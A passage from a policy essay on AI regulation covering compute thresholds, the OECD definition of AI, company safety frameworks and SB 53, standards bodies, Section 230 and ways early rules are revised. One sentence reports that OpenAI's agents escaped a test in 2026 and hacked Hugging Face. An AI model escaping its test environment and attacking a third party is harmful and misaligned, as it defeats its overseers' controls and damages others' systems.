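Developers can also get a more capable model without more training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to do this that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing ones, expand a finished model, or let a model compute for longer when it answers. In its example, a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need 10^24 in a model that tries many answers. Neither the executive order nor the AI Act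 counts the computation a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* still recommends compute thresholds as a first screen.

Updating the threshold would help for a while. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly and praises the Commission's power to do so. A California ballot proposal, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, reuses 10^26 as one of several tests of a company's size but would let a new commission adjust it.

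Replacements for compute thresholds also have problems. A Michigan bill ignores compute and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending is easy to audit, but more efficient training reduces both spending and compute. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they write code or solve scientific problems. Tests of dangerous capabilities most directly measure what lawmakers care about, but a developer can run them only after at least partly training the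 model.

A badly chosen threshold does the least harm when a regulator can make exceptions. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, and lets the developer of a model above that threshold argue that it is safe. California's SB 53 has neither option, so it depends much more on choosing the right threshold.

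Drafters of international agreements have not converged on a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set compute thresholds, none at 10^26 operations. The thresholds range from 10^22, above which a government would license or monitor training, to 10^27, above which it would ban training. The practice of counting operations has spread much further than any one number. Researchers were recommending it before either the executive order or the AI Act, so a common cause may explain why both use it.

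### The OECD's definition of an AI system

A law on AI also has to define AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a definition in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The first version described a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people. The second allows for "implicit" objectives, since a model can learn goals that nobody wrote down. It also adds "content" to the list of outputs, because systems such as ChatGPT produce text and pictures.

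Those edits make it possible to see which version later drafters copied:

| Text | Objectives | Outputs it names |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| US National AI Initiative Act, 2021 | Human-defined | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| OECD, 2023 | Explicit or implicit | The same, and content |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Explicit or implicit | The same, and content |
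| California's SB 53, 2025 | Explicit or implicit | Any that can influence an environment |

The American statute copied the OECD's first definition almost word for word, and Congress has not updated it to match the OECD's revision. California's wording combines two sources. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047 described AI as an "engineered or machine based system" with "explicit or implicit" objectives, and SB 53 later used that bill's definition. The word "engineered" came from a 2023 framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, and "explicit or implicit" came from the OECD's revision ten months later.

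The OECD's definition of AI probably influenced the EU's partly because it came first. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI through a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. Lawmakers dropped the list and adopted the OECD's approach, and the AI Act's preamble cites international convergence as a reason for aligning the definition with the work of international organisations. The EU's work also influenced the OECD, which finished its revision a month before the EU's final negotiations, and many of the same governments took part in both. Governments could still choose other wording, as Japan did in its 2025 law, which describes AI as technology that substitutes for human abilities such as reasoning and judgment.

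The OECD and EU definitions both require that an AI system "infers" how to produce its outputs, which is unclear in borderline cases. A lending program that learned from past loans clearly infers and a spreadsheet that adds up a column does not, but many statistical tools are in between. The European Commission had to publish guidelines on the question in February 2025. The vagueness matters less because the definition seldom decides a case alone. The AI Act's heavier duties depend on whether a system is high-risk, and SB 53's depend on compute.

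### From Anthropic's promise to state law

Developers above a compute threshold increasingly have to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. AI companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer decides in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with only basic training to make and use a biological weapon. To test for that capability, it might ask novices to carry out simulated steps towards such a weapon, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

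Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI safety levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and committed the company to pause training if a model reached a level for which its safeguards were not ready. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both kept capability thresholds that trigger stronger controls but used their own categories and names.

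At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish such frameworks. In July 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI made them a way to comply with the AI Act. SB 53 then required them by law.

| Step | Whom it binds | What happens if safeguards fall short | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Anthropic | The company pauses training | Anthropic itself |
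| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies that signed | In the extreme, they do not develop or deploy the model | Nobody, apart from public pressure |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers of systemic-risk models that sign | They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable | The EU's AI Office, through fines under the AI Act |
| SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | California's attorney general, through fines of up to $1 million per violation |

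The frameworks became more enforceable as they moved into law, but California's law left out the promise to stop. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU code is more demanding. It requires every signatory to report to the AI Office and to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

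A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", in a statement quoted in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also objects that the companies' frameworks and the compute thresholds specify little about who may use a dangerous capability once it exists.

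The case for the Californian approach rests on uncertainty about AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting too soon can entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws. They report that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and they expect California's first decisions on how to apply it to shape the state's policy for years.

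The evidence has already prompted calls for stronger rules. When OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November the state government recommended that the state itself set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

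Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now also wants binding rules, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier development. Risk assessment and testing come from the company frameworks, but with outside evaluators, developers would no longer be the only ones judging their own results.

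### NIST, ISO and the European standards

SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how their frameworks align with recognised risk-management standards, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Three competing sets of standards could serve this purpose, or a similar one in other laws.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is a free, voluntary guide that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published by two international standards organisations in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the company meets them. The European standards support the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company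 that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law.

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | About 18 months | Nearly a year after NIST's | More than three years for the first, from the Commission's request in May 2023 |
| Who wrote it | Agency staff, with comments from more than 240 organisations | Experts from national standards bodies, which vote by country | A joint European committee of national bodies, with industry and consumer groups |
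| Adoption | American state laws refer to it | Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic, among others, hold certificates | Legal effect since October 2026 |

NIST was fastest because it could decide when to publish without a vote, and its framework created no legal duties for anyone to fight over. Lawmakers later gave NIST's work legal effect. A 2024 Colorado law named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to some companies that follow NIST's supplement on generative AI or a comparable framework. Like the government contracts in the worked example, these references add users who might otherwise have chosen something else.

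The European committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged because that standard helps a company pursue its own objectives for AI, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter reproduces an explanation of the delay that also includes the standards' complexity, the committee's limited resources, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

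Participation was wide, but some people questioned how open the process was and how varied the committee's experts were, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman followed. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, did contribute to the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

To publish standards faster, CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations behind the committee, decided in October 2025 that they could skip the formal vote on a draft if it passed its public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation would wait for the next version. The first version can therefore be published with faults that people have already pointed out. The committee would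 start on the revision immediately, but companies that build their procedures around the first version will have to pay to change them.

The first European standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Digital Policy Alert reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one reason for changing the AI Act.

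The presumption of conformity can outweigh a rival standard's long head start. In the worked example, a company gives up its favourite standard only when the other has at least four more users. If following B also saved each company legal costs worth 10, companies that prefer A would choose B even if A had six more users, because B would be worth 16.5 plus its number of users and A only 10 plus its number of users. The presumption gives European providers of high-risk systems such a reason to choose EN 18286 over an older international standard, but not companies that sell no high-risk systems in Europe.

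### How firmly each has locked in

The 10^26 threshold passes the first two parts of the test for lock-in within the United States. California and New York adopted it in identical wording, so they would likely have used another number if the executive order had. It fails the third part because a legislature can change the figure in a single bill, and developers would not have to rebuild any model or renegotiate any contract. The number has lasted because it is convenient and nobody had shown before Kaplan's disclosure how many leading models it missed.

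The use of compute as a measure is more firmly established than any particular threshold. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the department that reviews SB 53's definitions to prefer ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Those criteria favour compute over tests of a model's capabilities, so the department may well recommend a new threshold but still measure it in compute.

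The OECD's definition passes the first two parts of the test more widely, but a country that abandoned it would lose little. Companies would have to check a second definition, which is a small burden while most of their duties depend on other terms. Governments could not easily improve the definition together, though, because each would have to amend its own law. Congress did not follow the 2023 revision, which shows that an old version can survive even after the OECD has replaced it.

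It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's framework changed the outcome. Many other companies copied its structure, and several legislatures now require similar documents. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was recommending such policies in the same month, and the British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit that November. Another company would probably have published a similar framework within months. Anthropic's version may have entrenched the assumption that developers set their own danger levels, which remains in SB 53. California could abandon that assumption fairly easily, since companies could reuse their existing tests to meet state standards.

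Both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 have users who changed their conduct to comply, but the Europeans still wrote their own standard, EN 18286. NIST published a table matching its framework with the ISO standard, which makes it easier to move between them, and a company can let its ISO certificate lapse when it expires, normally after three years. EN 18286 could be harder to leave, because a company that did so would lose the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act and would have to show compliance another way.

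## How early rules survive or are undone

Most AI rulings are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last, so an older ruling about the internet is a better guide. In April 1995, days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted notices on America Online (AOL) advertising T-shirts that glorified the attack. According to the case summary in Internet Library, the notices gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received a great many angry calls and complained to AOL, but similar notices kept appearing, and he sued the company for acting too slowly.

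AOL relied on Section 230, a US law from February 1996. It shields online services from liability for their users' posts by providing that a service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information someone else provides. Congress passed it partly to undo another first ruling, then less than nine months old. In May 1995 a New York trial court had held AOL's rival Prodigy responsible for its users' posts because Prodigy screened some of them, which gave services a reason to screen nothing.

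### The holding in *Zeran*

American libel law treats publishers, such as newspapers, more strictly than distributors, such as bookshops. A distributor is liable only if it knows or should know that something it sells is defamatory. Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher, and that his complaint had made it liable as a distributor.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected this in November 1997. In *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) wrote for the court that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute protects both. He also worried that making services liable after a complaint would lead them to remove lawful posts. For example, a service might receive 10,000 complaints a month, of which 500 are justified. Reviewing them all properly at $40 each would cost $400,000. Deleting every post complained about would cost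 almost nothing, so a cautious service would remove 9,500 lawful posts along with the 500 unlawful ones.

The Supreme Court declined to review the *Zeran* decision in June 1998. Many other federal courts then followed it, including the Third and Ninth Circuits, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc. (4th Cir.)*. State courts also followed it. In *Doe v. AOL*, a Florida appeals court relied on *Zeran* to uphold the dismissal of another suit against the company, and the state's supreme court agreed in 2001 by four votes to three.

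Review sites, video platforms and social networks developed under this rule. They could publish millions of posts without checking them first and expect judges to dismiss most lawsuits over those posts early.

### Too broad, or approved by Congress

Critics say the court gave AOL more protection than Congress had. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the judges went well beyond the statute and its history by reading a broad aim of promoting free speech into a law meant to encourage screening. A service that faces no liability even after a complaint has less reason to remove content. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar criticism in 2020, suggesting that Section 230 might leave distributor liability intact.

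The usual reply is that Congress has had almost three decades to correct the courts and has not done so. In 2002 a House committee wrote that courts had interpreted the section correctly, and cited *Zeran*. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking but left the main rule alone. The committee's statement is useful evidence of approval, but Congress's failure to act is much weaker evidence, because a bill can fail for many reasons and some members want platforms to have less protection while others want them to remove less content.

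*Zeran* comes closer than any AI ruling to passing the test for lock-in. Courts and companies adopted it. The order of cases plausibly mattered, because three Florida justices and a California appeals court read the same words differently, which shows that the text allowed more than one reading. Abandoning the rule would also cost far more now than in 1997. In the example above, a service a thousand times larger would have to pay $400 million a month for reviews.

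The rule did not take hold worldwide, however. An EU directive of 2000 protects a website that hosts unlawful material only until the site learns of it, which is roughly what Zeran wanted. Congress itself chose a notice system for copyright in 1998, and the large platforms grew up under that system too. The mass deletions that were feared under a notice system were a real problem, but they probably would not have stopped large platforms from growing.

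### Section 230 in 2026

American courts have narrowed Section 230's protection without overruling *Zeran*. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because the complaint concerned the product's design rather than a user's post. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech. A Los Angeles jury has since found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content.

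In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a platform cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230's protection. The judges reasoned that the section provides a defence to liability but no right to avoid the lawsuit altogether. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will face longer and costlier cases. Mike Masnick complains in Techdirt's *section 230* that the panel dismissed the Ninth Circuit's own earlier statements as loose wording or dicta. If he is right, a court can remove much of a rule's practical value without overturning its holding.

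It is doubtful that Section 230 covers chatbots. It shields online services only from liability for information that comes from someone else, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a source of that information. A developer is at least arguably responsible for a new sentence its chatbot composes. The developer has a better argument for protection if the chatbot only quotes a web page. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said they do not think it covers generative AI.

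No federal appeals court appears to have settled the Section 230 question, and developers have other defences. A woman whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she disputes this defence. If courts decide such cases on these grounds, the Section 230 question could stay open for years.

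The Regional Court of Munich has already answered a similar question under German law. It temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries, because it considered the summaries Google's own content (Techdirt, *liability*). Some American states have also legislated without waiting for the courts. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with laws on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect in 2027. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so a lawsuit over one of these laws may finally lead an appeals court to decide whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

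### Three early AI rules that changed quickly

*Zeran* gained support for decades before courts began to narrow it. Three of the best-known early AI rules changed within about two years.

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Some of its effects outlasted it. Its compute threshold survived in state law, and when the White House replaced the guidance on how federal agencies use AI, it kept the requirement that agencies appoint chief AI officers. Developers had little to dismantle because the Commerce Department never finished the detailed reporting rules it proposed in 2024.

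The EU changed its AI Act before the duties for high-risk systems began. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them (Euronews, 2025). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the lateness of technical standards and of the national authorities that would supervise companies.

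The amendment also softened a duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support employees' learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that employees understand it well enough. The amendment strengthened the Act elsewhere by banning, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

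A delay can have permanent effects, because the duties generally do not cover high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties took effect, as long as their design stays the same. A company that launches software for screening job applicants in early 2027 can keep selling that design after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the start.

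In May 2024 Colorado became one of the first American states to pass a general law on AI. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination from February 2026, but the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* recounts. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on free speech and other constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department soon joined the suit. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order.

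Colorado's attorney general then agreed to suspend enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April. Four days later, legislators introduced a bill to replace the 2024 law, which never took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill passed its final votes by 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

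The new law keeps some of the old one's purpose. If a company uses an automated system that materially influences a decision about someone's job, loan, housing or medical care, it must tell them. If they are turned down, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can ask for false data to be corrected and for a human to review the decision. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists what legislators dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and compulsory risk-management programmes. The 2024 law's rules for those programmes had referred to the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so both standards lost some legal support.

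Colorado's old law required companies to look for discrimination in advance, whereas a rejected applicant now has to ask for a review after the harm. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its results, which fairly describes only the parts that survived.

| Rule | Original plan | Position in early December 2026 |
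|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Reports on the largest models, from January 2024 | No longer in force |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | Due to start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | Due to start on 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado's AI law | Reasonable care, from 1 February 2026 | A narrower law starts on 1 January 2027 |

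All three were easy to change partly because few companies had reorganised their business around them. Companies that expect a change can also help bring it about. Suppose preparing early for a new duty costs €1 million and rushing at the end costs €1.6 million. If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that legislators will drop the duty, waiting costs it €0.8 million on average, so it waits. When most companies wait, they can truthfully tell legislators that industry is not ready.

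### Appeal, overruling and distinguishing

Appeal is the most direct way to undo a first ruling, and it works best early. An Australian appeal court overturned the first judgment in favour of an AI inventor before any foreign court had adopted it. But an appeal needs a losing party with the money and motive to continue, and a settlement rules it out, as happened in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Timing rules can also delay an appeal. After *California v. Meta*, a platform in the Ninth Circuit that loses an early argument over Section 230 may have to go through a full trial before it can appeal that decision.

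After the time for appeal has passed, only a court of sufficient rank can overrule a decision, and it must do so in a later case. Judges are especially reluctant to overrule a decision that interprets a statute, because they expect the legislature to fix any mistake. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the US Supreme Court kept a 1964 rule against charging patent royalties after a patent expires. The majority reasoned that Congress could have changed the rule and had declined to, and it did not defend the rule's economics. Judges also become more reluctant as a rule ages, because more contracts depend on it.

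Distinguishing an early ruling is the easiest way around it, because any judge can do it and nobody has to admit a mistake. The Snapchat and TikTok decisions are examples. A court only needs a relevant difference in the facts, and AI cases have many. However, the old rule still governs the cases it fits, and each exception creates a new boundary to argue about, as in Callander and Clark's model.

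### How often Congress overrides courts

Judges who leave mistakes to Congress assume that Congress will act. The legal scholar Richard Hasen counted how often it overrode the Supreme Court's interpretation of a statute:

| Period | Average overrides in each two-year Congress |
|---|---|
| 1975–1990 | 12 |
| 1991–2000 | 5.8 |
| 2001–2012 | 2.7 |

In the last of these periods the Court decided about 160 cases in two years, so there was roughly one override for every 60 decisions. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge used a broader definition and found more overrides, 275 between 1967 and 2011, but also a steep fall after 1998. Hasen blames political polarisation for the decline. A low rate alone could mean that Congress is content with most rulings, but growing contentment is unlikely to explain so large a fall. The fall also makes the reasoning in *Kimble* less convincing than it would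 have been in 1980.

An override may also fail to remove the old ruling's influence. Brian Broughman and Deborah Widiss compared precedents that Congress had overridden with precedents that courts had overruled, and found that citations fell far less after an override. The pattern held even when they looked only at the point that Congress had changed. Judges and lawyers may not notice a new statute, whereas legal databases clearly flag a precedent that a court has overruled.

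### Amendment, repeal and non-enforcement

Amendment is usually easier than repeal because it can satisfy people who want opposite changes. The EU's package offered companies more time and others a ban on sexual deepfakes. Amendment becomes harder as more bodies have to agree. Colorado passed its replacement in 13 days, though a task force had spent months preparing it. The EU took eight months, which was fast by its standards.

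Repeal leaves a gap, so legislators often pair it with a replacement, as Colorado did. Even a repealed law can influence others. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a July 2026 federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's 2024 act. Virginia's legislature had earlier passed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the governor vetoed it in 2025.

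An official can also leave a rule unenforced. This is quick and needs no vote, but gives companies little security. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" of the new law while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement does not bind the office later or define those words. The objection is reasonable, since the next attorney general could take a stricter view of conduct that this one ignored. Official restraint protects companies even less where private citizens can sue under a law, although Colorado's law gives them no new right to do so.

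Colorado's new law could still end up in court before anyone enforces it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and its order covers rules under any replacement law. If the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December, the company has until 28 January.

### Sunset clauses and review dates

Legislators can also plan for revision when they write a rule. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden to the law's supporters, who have to win a new vote that opponents only have to block. Colorado's new AI law applies a sunset to one small provision. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, where correction is possible. The law becomes stricter when that protection expires.

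Expiry dates do not guarantee a careful review. Congress put a time limit on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In 1976 Colorado passed the first state law on sunset reviews of government agencies, and about three dozen states copied it within a few years, before its results were known. Around a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews took too much time and money.

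A review date makes an official reconsider the law, but the law stays in force if nothing happens. The AI Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and the 2026 amendment cites that requirement when it explains the two new bans. The GDPR has a similar clause. The Commission published reviews in 2020 and 2024 without proposing to reopen the main rules, then proposed major changes in 2025 to improve economic competitiveness. Reviews may therefore matter less than whether politicians already want to act.

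### Delegated updates and sandboxes

A legislature can let a regulator update details, such as a compute threshold, without a new law. Under the AI Act, the Commission makes such updates through delegated acts. The 2026 amendment also lets the Commission use these acts to lift a requirement for products that other EU safety law already covers, but only if that law protects people equally well.

Delegation works best for technical details, since EU law does not allow the Commission to use it to change a law's essential elements. It can also be slow. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* describes how American agencies face so many procedural steps that they avoid revising their rules, a problem lawyers call ossification. The agencies issue informal guidance instead, which is quicker but less open to public scrutiny.

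Regulatory sandboxes produce evidence before a rule becomes fixed by letting companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and a study of it by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that participating firms raised about 15% more capital than they otherwise would have. This benefits the firms but is little evidence of whether the regulator wrote better rules. Companies also volunteer for sandboxes, so a regulator may learn mostly from careful firms with promising products, which is similar to the problem Schauer warns about with unusual court cases.

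### The argument against future-proofing

Dickinson thinks legislators should mostly stop writing laws for new technologies. In his view, general rules against fraud, negligence and breach of contract already cover most of the harm. Lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies help write rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that makes social networks check users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, while the largest platforms can afford to comply.

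The history of Section 230 supports only part of this argument. Courts first applied general law to online services, and in *Prodigy* a court punished a company for trying to screen harmful posts. Congress had to pass Section 230 to correct that. *Zeran* shows that judge-made rules are not easy to revise either. But the statute has lasted partly because it is short and general, as Dickinson recommends for the rare cases that need new legislation.

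A more moderate position is to regulate uses of AI. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that lawmakers designed audits and impact assessments for systems with one task, such as scoring loan applicants. An evaluator can compare such a system's predictions with what borrowers later did. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so a regulator learns much less from the same audits and assessments. Wang and Barocas recommend regulating what people do with AI and using technical measures such as compute sparingly. Colorado's new law mostly fits this advice, because it applies to decisions about jobs or loans whatever kind of software a company uses. However, a law limited to known uses may miss dangers that come from a model's general abilities, such as help with designing weapons.

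### Who benefits when rules are easy to change

Every chance to revise a rule is also a chance to lobby. If opponents can force a contest over a rule every year, and its supporters have an 80% chance of winning each one, the rule has an 11% chance of surviving ten years unchanged (0.8^10). Supporters could reverse a loss, but usually only by paying for another campaign. Businesses can often afford to take part every time because each has a lot of money at stake, while the people a rule protects are numerous and seldom organised.

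Business and consumer groups both took part in Colorado's rulemaking, though not with equal resources. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes at a hearing in October 2026. Crenshaw wanted at least twelve more months. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules at the same hearing.

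The revision was only partly a victory for lobbyists. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 law, also sponsored its replacement, which drew on the work of the governor's task force, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Committee Unanimously Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework*. Rigid rules also attract lobbying, but they concentrate it on the first draft, when legislators know least about the technology and depend most on companies for information.

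Legislators can make some changes easier than others. The EU, for example, lets the Commission remove duplicate requirements only where other safety law protects people equally well. Someone still has to judge whether the protection is equal. Companies will send the Commission detailed evidence on that question, and consumer groups will need enough money and expertise to check it.
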